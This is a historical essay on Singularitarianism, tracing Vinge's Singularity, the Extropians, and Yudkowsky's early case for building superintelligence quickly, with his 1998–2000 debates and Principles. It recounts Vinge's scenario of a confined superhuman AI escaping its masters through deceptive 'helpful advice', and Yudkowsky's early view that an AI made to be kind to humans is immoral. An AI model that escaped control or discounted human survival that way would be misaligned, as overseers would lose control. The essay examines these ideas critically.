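# Singularitarianism: the founding creed of the Singularity Institute

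## Vinge, the Extropians and the idea of a Singularity

Singularitarianism is the belief that people ought to create an intelligence greater than their own, and do it soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, gave the belief its definite form around 2000, when he was twenty. In July 2000 its supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to put it into practice. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and campaigns to stop anyone from building such an intelligence.

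Much of the creed predated Yudkowsky's version. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had argued that the arrival of a greater-than-human mind would be a sharp break in history. The Extropians, a mostly libertarian circle of the 1990s, argued that people should welcome technology that changes what a human being is. Yudkowsky read Vinge, joined the Extropians' mailing list, and drew a practical conclusion that neither Vinge nor the Extropians had drawn.

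### Vinge's argument

Vinge worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his non-fiction, describes a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He had run into this problem as a novelist. A writer who sets a story centuries ahead has to say what the inhabitants want and do, and Vinge saw no honest way to do that if they were much cleverer than the writer.

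Ten years later he made the case at length at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four ways a superhuman intelligence might arise: a computer might "wake up"; a large network might do so together with its users; the link between a person and a machine might grow so close that the pair counted as one superhuman mind; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his predicted date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over several decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

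The core of Vinge's argument is that the first such mind would invent faster than people do and could invent a more intelligent successor, which would repeat the step in less time. He compared this change to the rise of human intelligence. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals over generations, whereas people can test them in imagination and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds that ran such tests faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals.

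The British mathematician I. J. Good had already described this loop in 1965. He argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, so it would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge quoted this with approval but objected that Good had allowed for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

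The word was not new either. Stan Ulam had recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress speeding up. In Vinge's own usage, speed was not enough. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight. A person trying to predict what a strongly superhuman mind will do is in something like the dog's position, and this is the sense in which prediction fails at the Singularity. Vinge conceded that he had "only analogies to point to" for what came afterwards.

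Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. Most participants at a workshop in August 1992 had put computers ten to forty years behind the raw power of the brain, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If they were right, the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than computers. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and machines to become very powerful without ever waking up.

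Vinge subtitled the essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", but he was not at all sure that anyone would survive. He thought a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought confining the machine would fail too, and asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that would also lead to escape. Building rules into the machine's mind would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Human extinction was one possible result and, he added, perhaps not the most frightening. His only reassurance was that people would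 still set the initial conditions, and might nudge events in a kinder direction if they could work out which way that was. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence, which he thought easier than creating pure AI, would also be safer, but by the end of the essay he no longer claimed that it would.

Vinge, the source of the idea of a Singularity, was worried about it. He wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

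### The Extropians

The Extropians, who took up the Singularity most eagerly in the 1990s, were much more cheerful. They were the most organised and most libertarian branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing and death. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the philosopher Max More and a friend, T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988, in fifty copies. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. The magazine ran to seventeen issues, according to Reboil's *Extropy* entry, and its contributors included the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. Morrow coined "extropy" as a counterpart to entropy. It was a metaphor for the intelligence, vitality and growth that the Extropians valued, and in *The current definition of "extropy"*,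 More warned list members in 1996 against treating it as a scientific quantity.

More wrote the group's statement of belief and revised it several times. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), one of these versions, has seven headings: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. In it, More writes of the "absurdity of meekly accepting 'natural' limits to our life spans", and the group called such acceptance "deathism". Many of the group's hopes rested on cryonics and uploading. Cryonics means freezing a person at death in case later medicine can revive them. Members coined the word "cryocrastinate" for putting off the arrangements. Uploading means copying a personality from the brain into a computer, where it could be backed up and improved. The members knew that neither revival nor uploading existed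 yet.

A cover story in The Observer (1995) traced the Extropians' politics to Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek, and the group's vocabulary supports this. In a glossary that More (2001) compiled mostly from the magazine, a 1991 entry lists "Spontaneous Order" as one of five Extropian values. The phrase is Hayek's term for order that arises from many people's separate choices without a planner. Another entry, from 1989, defines "deep anarchy" as the view that the state has no real existence. By 1998 the tone was milder. "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order", and More said he was not attached to any particular economic structure, though he still rejected "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts". He favoured "careful and cautious development" of technology but refused to stifle its advance.

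Artificial intelligence had no special place in this programme. More's principles list it among a dozen or so promising fields, between electronic communications and neuroscience. His glossary defines the Singularity and credits Vinge, but describes it as the moment when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously". In Vinge's essay, the development that accelerates may well not be ours. The Extropian ideal was a person who improves himself by his own efforts, and More warned that faith in a superior force, whether God, the state or extraterrestrials, makes people passive. A creed that relied entirely on one superhuman mind would be hard to reconcile with these views, even if its followers meant to build the mind themselves.

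### Yudkowsky finds the book

Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979, according to the EA Forum, and grew up with transhumanist hopes. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to fellow enthusiasts four days before his nineteenth birthday, Yudkowsky (1998) named Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* as the book of his childhood. He had wanted to upload himself, walk through his favourite fictional worlds, build a planet and live more or less for ever.

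Then he borrowed Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read Vinge's description of the Singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down", after which people would no longer understand the world. He remembered thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. Some months later he published his first essay on the subject, "Staring into the Singularity". By 1998 he had come to think large parts of it were wrong.

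This dramatic account is a recollection, but an earlier message supports its outline. On 30 November 1996, Yudkowsky, aged seventeen, told the Extropians' list that he had first met the idea in Vinge's postscript to "Bookworm, Run!", a story in the same collection. The message survives in a reply, *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996), by Damien R. Sullivan, who used a pen name from one of Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky was already drafting a letter to spread the idea of the Singularity to "a majority of the human race ASAP". He wanted his helpers to avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, because they were promoting the Singularity and "not the cult phenomenon".

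Sullivan answered that the strong form of the Singularity might be the more cultish of the two. He also questioned a supporting claim, that a human from a few thousand years ago could not understand modern society. He agreed that most adults from that time would be terribly confused, but a child brought up here would presumably be no different from any other child. He asked whether the world after the Singularity was supposed to baffle even humans who were raised in it. In some of Vinge's own stories, it does not. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Vinge's claim about prediction, which concerns people who live before the event and have had no such upbringing. It does cast doubt on the broader idea that no human mind could understand the later world.

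Vinge had described four paths to the Singularity without choosing among them. Yudkowsky's addition was to settle on AI, and by 1998 he was calling the kind he meant a seed AI. He defined it in the transhumanist *Lexicon of Terms* as "an AI designed for recursive self-improvement". Programmers write a system that starts below human level but can understand and alter its own source code. It makes itself somewhat more intelligent, the improved version is better at making improvements, and the rounds continue until the system is a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human mind. Good's machine had to outdo every human designer before the explosion could start. A seed AI needs only to reach a level from which each round makes the next one possible, which puts the first step much closer to what a small group of programmers might attempt. The definition doesn't establish whether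 such a level exists or how high it is, and the process stalls if the gains from each round shrink fast enough. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky based his guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity" on one particular seed AI design, which he had worked out in a long technical document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

### The word "Singularitarian"

Yudkowsky did not coin the name of his movement. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) acknowledged a previous definition, "which was not mine", of a Singularitarian as someone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". He took this to describe a believer. The definition does not require the believer to look forward to the event, and Vinge would have qualified. Yudkowsky narrowed the word to those who want the Singularity and work for it.

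Mark Plus, whom the Observer counted among the notable Extropians, seems to have coined the word "Singularitarian". The Alignment Forum entry on Singularitarianism quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Plus coined it, "didn't do much with it", and gave Yudkowsky ownership of it when he asked. Yudkowsky's account is credible because he had no reason to give the credit away, but he doesn't mention a year. The *Lexicon of Terms* dates the word to 1991 and gives Plus's meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". The *Lexicon* entry also cites the *Principles* of 2000, so it was written at least nine years after the date it gives.

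Plus was inventing words in 1991. More's glossary dates his "evoluture", an organism that evolution has produced, to June of that year and several of his other coinages to August. But when More updated the glossary in December 2001, he remarked that he had not yet added "obvious" terms such as "singularitarian". The date is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

The meaning had begun to shift well before Yudkowsky published his definition. In the message of September 1998 he wrote of a "Singularitarian philosophy" that offered a course of action. In the spring of 1999 a restricted mailing list opened for people with practical projects, and it expressly excluded general debate about the future. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, describes them as interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Other writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, later used the word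 "Singularitarian" more loosely.

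## The case for speed, 1996 to 1999

The phrase "as fast as possible" predates the 1999 mailing list. On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky told the Extropians in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that he had published "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote that the essay included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

He called it interim because he had looked for the actual meaning of life and had not found it. Two weeks later Yudkowsky explained to the list that he had settled for a goal that would lead to the answer, "Find the Meaning via Singularity". He developed the idea over the next three years, chiefly in the post "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams" (September 1998) and in the "Frequently Asked Questions about the Meaning of Life" (1999). Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

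1. We do not know what, if anything, is ultimately valuable.
2. An intelligence greater than ours could find out.
3. If nothing is valuable, nothing is lost by trying.
4. So we should create that intelligence.

Premise 1 comes from the idea of an interim meaning in "Staring into the Singularity". The FAQ gives the fullest version of premise 2, and premise 3 comes from "Breaker of Dreams". All three texts reach the same conclusion. The announcement and the list messages are safer evidence for 1996 than "Staring into the Singularity", because Yudkowsky kept revising that essay. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version earlier than one updated in 2000.

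### The premises

Yudkowsky reached premise 1 by asking what justifies a goal. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and wants to blow their nose because it itches. Evolution made itching unpleasant, and the chain stops there. He thought nearly all human goals end this way, in something that evolution or upbringing instilled without justification. A real meaning of life would be a goal that justified itself. He compared it to a First Cause and inferred that it would hold for every mind, whatever that mind wanted.

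Damien Sullivan, Yudkowsky's opponent in the exchange, asked whose life was supposed to have this meaning, adding that as far as he was concerned, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky replied that even if the answer were a private experience such as pleasure, the justification would apply to everyone's pleasure. But the comparison with a First Cause only describes what a self-justifying goal would be like, and gives no reason to think that one exists.

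By December 1998 the premise had a label, RA1, and a blunter wording: "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, said it was false. He argued that everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and could write down many more such truths. Some of those truths, he said, might count against causing a Singularity regardless of the consequences. Yudkowsky answered that he did not know torture to be wrong. He put the probability that it was "not right" at 90% or more, but allowed that pain might have no moral weight while the torturer's joy did. He added that he would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer", and that the ends cannot justify the means for any being short of superintelligence.

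Bostrom had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky was right that nobody is certain about morality, but a person can be uncertain and still be 90% sure that torture is wrong. Yudkowsky's argument works only if we know much less than that, so little that our moral opinions cannot count against a course of action that might kill everyone.

Yudkowsky supported premise 2 with a theory of what greater intelligence would be like. In "Staring into the Singularity" he measured smartness by what a mind finds obvious, can invent and can comprehend. He imagined an upgrade, a "Perceptual Transcend", after which everything the old mind could have invented would be obvious to the new one. Such a mind would take in all human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture. He admitted that he had come up with this in about thirty seconds.

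Sullivan suspected that intelligence might level off instead. He borrowed an illustration from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In it, the programming language BlooP can compute only some things, FlooP can compute anything that any computer can, and GlooP, the supposed next step up, turns out not to exist. Sullivan suggested that human minds might already have reached FlooP. Yudkowsky replied that it hardly matters what a human brain could follow in principle if following it would take billions of years. This is a good answer about capacity, but the theory of smartness does not help settle whether more capacity would produce an answer in ethics.

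Yudkowsky (1999) took the idea further in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. In the version he updated in 2000, he wrote that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors". He thought we might live to see the ultimate ends of existence, whatever they are. He also said that an AI that starts with no goals at all could reason its way to some. An admirer reproduced this passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Real meaning of life has been found*. A commenter there objected that a mind with no goals has no reason to start reasoning, and that a mind that already has a goal might discover a different one but would have no reason to adopt it.

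The commenter had found the weakest point in the argument, which works only if the greater mind acts on what it discovers to be valuable. In 1996 Yudkowsky was confident that "the Powers will be ethical", using Vinge's fictional name for superhuman minds. He expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to question all its goals and so begin looking for the meaning of life. He conceded that he could not disprove the existence of Powers not bound by ethics, and that much would depend on how far a mind could redesign itself. A list member called Hara Ra remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the discussion into theology.

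Bostrom made the objection more precise. He wrote that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. Yudkowsky quoted this passage on 6 December 1998. He had already granted that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". He saw no way to find out whether they were "short of trying it", an experiment nobody could repeat if it went badly. In the early 2000s he gave up his confidence that superintelligences would be bound by morality.

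Premise 3 deals with the possibility that the search finds nothing. In "Singularity Analysis" (1998), Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless. A superintelligence that became certain of this would lose its interim goal of finding out, and would stop. He did not worry about meaninglessness while it was less than certain, because it "cancels out" of decisions about where to put one's effort.

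The arithmetic behind this is sound. If *p* is the probability that anything is valuable at all, the expected value of an action is *p* times its value if something matters, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. Since *p* multiplies every option equally, it cannot change which option is best unless *p* is zero, in which case every option has an expected value of zero.

The zero is harder to defend. Yudkowsky assigned it to every world without objective meaning, and in 1996 he wrote that in such a world he would not, ethically speaking, care if we were "ground up for spare atoms". Bostrom thought that human survival could matter even if no value existed apart from human concerns. He pointed out that "good" and "moral" are words in a human language, so it would be no surprise if their meaning were connected with what humans care about. He also held that our morality is no less real for being an accident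 of evolution. Yudkowsky replied with a parody that applied the same argument to reality instead of morality. Someone 500 years ago, he said, could have defended the flat Earth on the ground that "real" and "true" are also human words. The parody works only if there are moral facts that are independent of us in the way the shape of the Earth is, which Bostrom doubted. On Bostrom's view, there is still a great deal to lose in a world without objective meaning, so premise 3 fails.

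### From 0% to 90%

In 1996, Yudkowsky had also been sure that ethical Powers "won't knock us off". By "Breaker of Dreams", on 7 September 1998, he still believed that the Powers would be ethical, but he thought they might take humans apart merely because it was efficient. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and the entire human race as the only reward for his work. He described his commitment as "fairly unaffected by the above probabilities varying between 0% and 90%".

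The probabilities "above" were for three pairs of alternatives: life in general has a meaning or has none, human life in particular has one or has none, and the Singularity will upgrade us or kill us. He did not say which alternative in each pair he meant, but it was most likely the bleaker one. The range stays below 100%, which fits his remark in "Singularity Analysis" that meaninglessness would worry him only if it were certain.

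The claim is correct for the meaning of life in general if we accept his value of zero, because the probability cancels, as shown above. But it does not cancel for the meaning of human life in particular. If something is valuable but human beings are not, then our deaths are no loss and a superior successor may be worth a great deal, so a higher probability of this case strengthens the argument for the Singularity.

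The probability that we die, by contrast, depends on what people do. Some choices about when and how to build the superintelligence may be more dangerous than others, so a comparison of those choices has to include the risk of death.

An example with invented figures, none of them Yudkowsky's, illustrates the difference. Suppose that hurrying carries a 50% risk that superintelligence kills everyone. Waiting reduces that risk to 20%, but adds a 10% risk that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first and leaves no successor. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 0.5 if it hurries and 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, if it waits. We can score human survival as 1 and extinction without a successor as 0, but we still have to decide how to score a future in which a superintelligence has replaced us.

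| Value of a successor that replaces us | Hurry | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None: only human survival counts | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Half as much as our survival | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| As much as our survival | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The conclusion therefore depends on how much we value the successor. On these figures, hurrying is better than waiting only if a successor is worth more than about 69% of our own survival. If a successor is worth as much as our survival, hurrying scores 1 however likely we are to die, because all its outcomes are equally good. Someone who values only human survival would switch to waiting once the risk from hurrying passed 28%.

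Yudkowsky gave no number for the successor in the post, but his sympathies were fairly clear. He wrote that humanity would certainly be dead in a billion years anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater". The next day, he discussed an attempt to control the Singularity that left the world "scoured bare" before a superintelligence arose. He wrote that he might find that outcome acceptable, though he did not think anyone else would.

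Yudkowsky would probably have objected to the table, because he thought no human should fill in the value of the successor. Paul Hughes, another list member, had told him that he would choose survival over logic every time. In a later reply, which Hughes quoted, Yudkowsky denied proposing to exterminate anybody. He was willing to defer to superintelligence on whether extermination was right, and would not change his mind even if he knew that the result would be our death. He added that he was not the one making the decision.

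This deference is less modest than it sounds, because it assumes that a superintelligence acts on the truth about ethics. Deferring makes some sense if the superintelligence kills everyone because it has correctly worked out that it should, but it could also do so by mistake or because it does not care. Treating those deaths as acceptable too requires the assumption, so the 0% to 90% claim also relies on the belief that the Powers will be ethical.

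### Whether to wait

A second way to argue for hurrying is to claim that waiting is riskier. In the example, if the chance of another catastrophe is above 37.5% instead of 10%, hurrying is better even for someone who cares only about human survival. Yudkowsky made this kind of argument in most of his answers to critics on the list.

Bostrom was fairly sure that if postponing the Singularity by a year would greatly raise everyone's chance of surviving it, the right thing was to wait. Yudkowsky answered that it would depend on how the delay affected the chance of a Singularity. He did not morally care when it happened, provided it came within the next thousand years or so. The universe had already lasted fifteen billion years, and he suspected that urgency was "a human perversion". He was in a hurry because he thought that the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to destroy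 itself first. He mentioned the 150,000 people who die each day only in passing, in a question to Bostrom.

So the argument from moral ignorance gave Yudkowsky a reason to want superintelligence, but not to want it soon. The 1996 goal of reaching it "as fast as possible" came to depend on a forecast about war.

A list member who signed as den Otter had attacked this forecast in September 1998. He accepted the Singularity but wanted to reach it by "uplifting" human beings, which meant gradually uploading and augmenting them until they were superintelligent themselves. He thought this would probably take longer than building an AI, so he weighed the risk of a worldwide disaster during those extra months or years against the risk that an AI would end our existence. He thought waiting was better, partly because people might be able to move into space within a decade or two, out of reach of a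 war on Earth. He did not share Yudkowsky's willingness to be replaced. He would not have been satisfied with an uploaded copy of himself, "let alone some completely alien form of life".

Yudkowsky told den Otter that the world was unstable and that the only real choice was between a Singularity and death in a nuclear war or a "nanowar", a war fought with molecular machines, so waiting was not an option. He thought enhancing human brains would take at least a decade and probably more, since it would have to begin in infancy to be really effective. He expected the first enhanced humans to build an AI anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. He also thought uploading would come too late, telling another member that by the time nanotechnology was good enough for it, someone would long since have reduced the Earth to "a boiling puddle of goo".

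Six months later he put dates on the forecast. His realistic estimate for a seed AI that surpassed humans was 2020, with nanowar before 2015. His most optimistic date for an AI built to his own design, which he called Elisson, was 2006, and his earliest date for nanowar was 2003. In either case the war could come before the AI. In a passage that den Otter quoted in March 1999, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance and called the altruistic argument a supplement to the "very practical theory" that everyone would die unless transhuman intelligence arrived soon.

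All of those dates have passed without a nanowar. That does not prove the danger was small, since people sometimes survive large risks. But Yudkowsky had told den Otter that catastrophe and Singularity were the only two stable outcomes, and his timetable did not allow for decades without either. Those decades have since passed, so the few extra years den Otter wanted were available.

Den Otter concluded from the same forecast that people needed a spacecraft or a Mars base that could keep them alive for ten years or more. Yudkowsky saw no point in trying to save some people and not others. He thought there was an "effectively zero" chance that a few humans would pass through the Singularity with their selves intact while the rest died, because anyone whose self survived would not kill their fellow humans.

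They also disagreed about whom to trust. Den Otter had asked whether Yudkowsky trusted an AI more than himself, and in March 1999 Yudkowsky answered that he did. He said he knew how Elisson's motives worked because he had designed them, and that he would not trust any mind whose source code he could not see, including his own. But Elisson was still a design on paper, so he was comparing its intended motives with people's actual motives.

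In March 2000 den Otter divided the dispute into a practical question, whether uploading offered a better chance of survival than AI, and a philosophical one, whether one's own survival mattered more than creating superintelligent successors. Yudkowsky said that he was not asking den Otter to give up his selfishness, but trying to show that the correct action was "invariant under selfishness, altruism, and Externalism". Externalism was his name for the assumptions behind the argument from moral ignorance. He was now claiming that hurrying was the better choice in every row of the example's table. That is possible only if the risk of waiting is high enough, and den Otter was still asking him how he had arrived at his figures.

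Bostrom's last proposal in the 1998 exchange was to change the risk itself by defining a moral system that placed great value on human survival and giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it (Bostrom 1998). Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert. Bostrom suggested climbing into the driver's seat while the truck was still slow.

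Yudkowsky replied that the designers might get it wrong. An AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their own boredom. Bostrom thought the risk slim and suggested a clause that would let humans overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky also replied that making sure the superintelligence was kind to humans would be immoral in itself, as immoral as torturing children to death and "with a much higher certainty of evil". He had similarly warned in 1996 against building anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics into an AI, because such rules might prevent it from acting on the meaning of life once it had found it.

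Bostrom said he would not vote to "engineer our own martyrdom". His other argument did not depend on self-interest. He argued that a superintelligence would need very little of the universe's resources to support a few humans who declined to upload. If human life turned out to have great moral value, having allowed its destruction would be a catastrophe hundreds of times worse than Hitler's crimes. He called the safeguard a "moral insurance policy". It follows naturally from Yudkowsky's own first premise, since people who do not know what is valuable have good reason to avoid destroying something that might be.

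## The nine Singularitarian Principles of January 2000

The Principles, dated 1 January 2000, set out who counts as a supporter of the Singularity, whereas Yudkowsky's arguments with Bostrom and den Otter were about whether anyone should want one, and how soon. In the preface, Yudkowsky predicted that a few years before the Singularity, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to start a superintelligence, everyone who took the Singularity seriously would try to influence it. He expected "a madhouse", and wanted the word "Singularitarian" to still mean something when that happened.

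His first attempt, draft 0.1, was a strict definition in which each principle was meant to be an absolute test that would apply even to an AI. He found that he had to hedge most of the principles until they were no longer interesting. Four met the standard, and he called them definitional. He called the other five descriptive, because they describe what most Singularitarians think and an individual Singularitarian may reject them.

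| Principle | Kind | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | What people believe about the Singularity shapes them |
| Activism | Definitional | A Singularitarian acts to make the Singularity more likely |
| Ultratechnology | Definitional | The Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology |
| Globalism | Definitional | The Singularity happens to the whole human race, and its supporters share the common fate |
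| Apotheosis | Descriptive | The Singularity may bring every human being endless life and growth |
| Solidarity | Descriptive | Humanity's best chance of survival is to create the Singularity quickly |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | Greater minds will see further into the deepest questions than we can |
| Independence | Descriptive | Each supporter pursues the Singularity as a personal goal, under nobody's authority |
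| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Supporters do not try to ban or hold back other people's technologies |

Yudkowsky wrote that the Principles "surely are not articles of faith". He claimed no special authority to define them, and said people could challenge most of them, or renounce them entirely, and still be Singularitarians, though someone who agreed with none of the nine was almost certainly not one. But he openly wanted the list to hold the community together, let people say "Singularitarians believe", and to some extent "shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme", a meme being an idea that spreads from mind to mind. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, Gordon Worley accepted Yudkowsky's disclaimer and told newcomers that the Principles were "just his ideas about how Singularitarians should be".

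### The revision of 2001

The surviving text is version 1.0.2 of an "extended edition", which Yudkowsky revised on 19 April 2001, so some of it may have been written more than a year after the date at the top. He had already remarked that the Principles needed revision on 11 October 2000, when he looked through them again just after recommending them to another member of the Extropians' list.

The mention of the institute under Activism is probably original, even though the institute did not exist before July 2000. Yudkowsky hoped there that things would pick up "shortly, with the creation of the Singularity Institute", which makes good sense in January 2000 and very little in April 2001. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), his announcement of the Plan on the evening of 1 January, already listed a chapter on "Starting a Singularity Institute". A remark under Independence, that the institute has no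 authority over other Singularitarians, could come from either year.

The passages on Friendly AI are more likely to be later insertions. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose designers give it goals that are good for humanity and will stay that way. In 1998 he had told Bostrom that making sure a superintelligence was kind to humans would be immoral. Under Apotheosis, he recalls a time when he was sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and adds that the invention of Friendly AI has made things more complicated. He seems to be correcting his own older text. The remarks on Friendly AI under Globalism and Intelligence are most likely insertions too, and both principles make sense without them. The surviving copy of his other document of that day, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), instead carries a note that much of it has become obsolete since the institute's creation.

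### Belief and action

Under the heading "Singularity", Yudkowsky listed points supporters could disagree on, such as how far the new minds would surpass us, and argued that these disagreements should make little difference to what they do. He thought someone who expects only very fast economic growth and an end to hunger should divide their efforts about the same way as someone who expects every human to live in a private paradise inside a planet-sized computer.

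That is hard to accept, because the first person has reason to support many kinds of research and not much reason to worry about the motives of any one machine, while the second has reason to worry about little except those motives. Yudkowsky was more persuasive about the effect on the believer. He thought that when people imagine the most intelligent mind they can, they begin to remodel themselves on it and learn to recognise some of their own reactions as merely human.

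The activism principle changed the meaning of "Singularitarian" from someone who believes in the Singularity to someone who acts. Yudkowsky described the Singularity as a major goal, one that generates its own plans and subgoals, so a person who has it does not wait for a chance to help. By his rough estimate, helping when an opportunity arises was 25% of the principle, looking for opportunities was 50%, and full-scale planning to create them was 80%, though he did not explain the remaining 20%.

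The scale was meant to measure will and dedication rather than planning, because planning also takes time and talent that not everyone has. He admitted that for the moment the activism of many supporters might "consist simply of waiting for something to do". This is a large concession, because it means supporters need only be willing to work for the Singularity.

He had applied an early form of the rule to the Singularitarians' mailing list. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, told prospective members that anyone trying to bring about the Singularity could join, even if they then said nothing for five years. For the merely curious, he was considering a weekly summary. But in the charter of *LIST*, he expected to relax the standard of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because he reckoned that the movement had plenty of brains and not enough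 money.

Activism also explains Yudkowsky's impatience with discussions of the movement itself. In September 2000, members were debating whether to rename themselves "Singularians", and the novelist Damien Broderick suggested "Vernans", after Vinge. Yudkowsky replied that they were missing the point, because Singularitarians cared about "the physical event in our physical future", not the idea or its inventors. The principle of Ultratechnology, which rules out mystical routes to the Singularity, follows from the same view, because people can work towards a physical event. In explaining this principle, he distinguished a natural event, which happens because people make it happen, from destiny, which happens whatever they do. Worley nevertheless told newcomers that Singularitarians regarded the Singularity as inevitable and therefore concentrated on making it safe.

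### No private Singularity

Globalism came out of the quarrel with den Otter. In March 1999 den Otter had written that any Power "which isn't you" was an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he himself could transcend. Yudkowsky replied that if only one human can ever become a Power, everyone has a reason to sabotage everyone else, and a given person's chance of winning starts at one in six billion. He was willing to raise den Otter's chance to one in a hundred at most. A benevolent AI would upgrade everybody, he argued, so even a completely selfish person should prefer AI if its chance of being benevolent is better than one in a hundred.

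In the Principles, Yudkowsky gave two separate grounds for Globalism. One was a prediction that the Singularity would not transform some people and leave out others. He thought that only forces of roughly human size would be sensitive to the differences between people, and he expected the forces of the Singularity to be so much larger that those differences "wouldn't raise a blip". But if a superintelligence obeyed its builders, it would matter a great deal who they were, however powerful it was. Yudkowsky called the prediction his personal opinion and allowed that the first group to develop AI might "win all the marbles".

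His other ground was definitional, and he explained it by comparison with the word "libertarian". A libertarian advocates liberty for a whole society, while someone who wants liberty only for himself might just as well support a dictatorship. Motives do not determine who counts as a libertarian. Objectivists, the followers of Ayn Rand, are libertarians even though they consider altruism evil, and so is a person who supports liberty on an astrologer's advice.

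Likewise, Yudkowsky argued, a Singularitarian advocates a Singularity for the human race and can have any reason for doing so. They can want to become a god, so long as they believe that everyone else can become one too. They can expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, so long as they expect to die with the rest. They can believe that the first group to build an AI will control the universe, but then they must be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian build it. Yudkowsky called someone who means to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind a "posthumanist", not a Singularitarian. That description fits den Otter's position in March 1999. By that September, den Otter was promoting his own creed, Transtopianism, whose goal was "infinite existence under the best possible conditions" and whose motive was enlightened self-interest.

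The comparison with libertarians works for some of these cases but not the last. A selfish libertarian can support other people's liberty because a free society protects his own. But a selfish person who is convinced that the winner will take everything would have to care about something besides himself to let somebody else win. Globalism allows for any motive only where people's interests coincide, and Yudkowsky was sure they did because of his prediction about tidal waves. If that prediction is wrong, the definition requires a good deal of altruism.

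He had a practical reason for making Globalism a condition of membership. He thought it quite likely that people would try to hijack the idea for a Singularity of the few, and that others would then correctly call them Nazis.

### Whether the creed was a moral imperative

Readers have often read Singularitarianism as a moral cause. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Singularitarianism* describes the early movement as an activist stance that aimed at a singularity "for the benefit of humanity as a whole". From that description, a reader could easily conclude that the creed makes bringing about the Singularity a moral duty.

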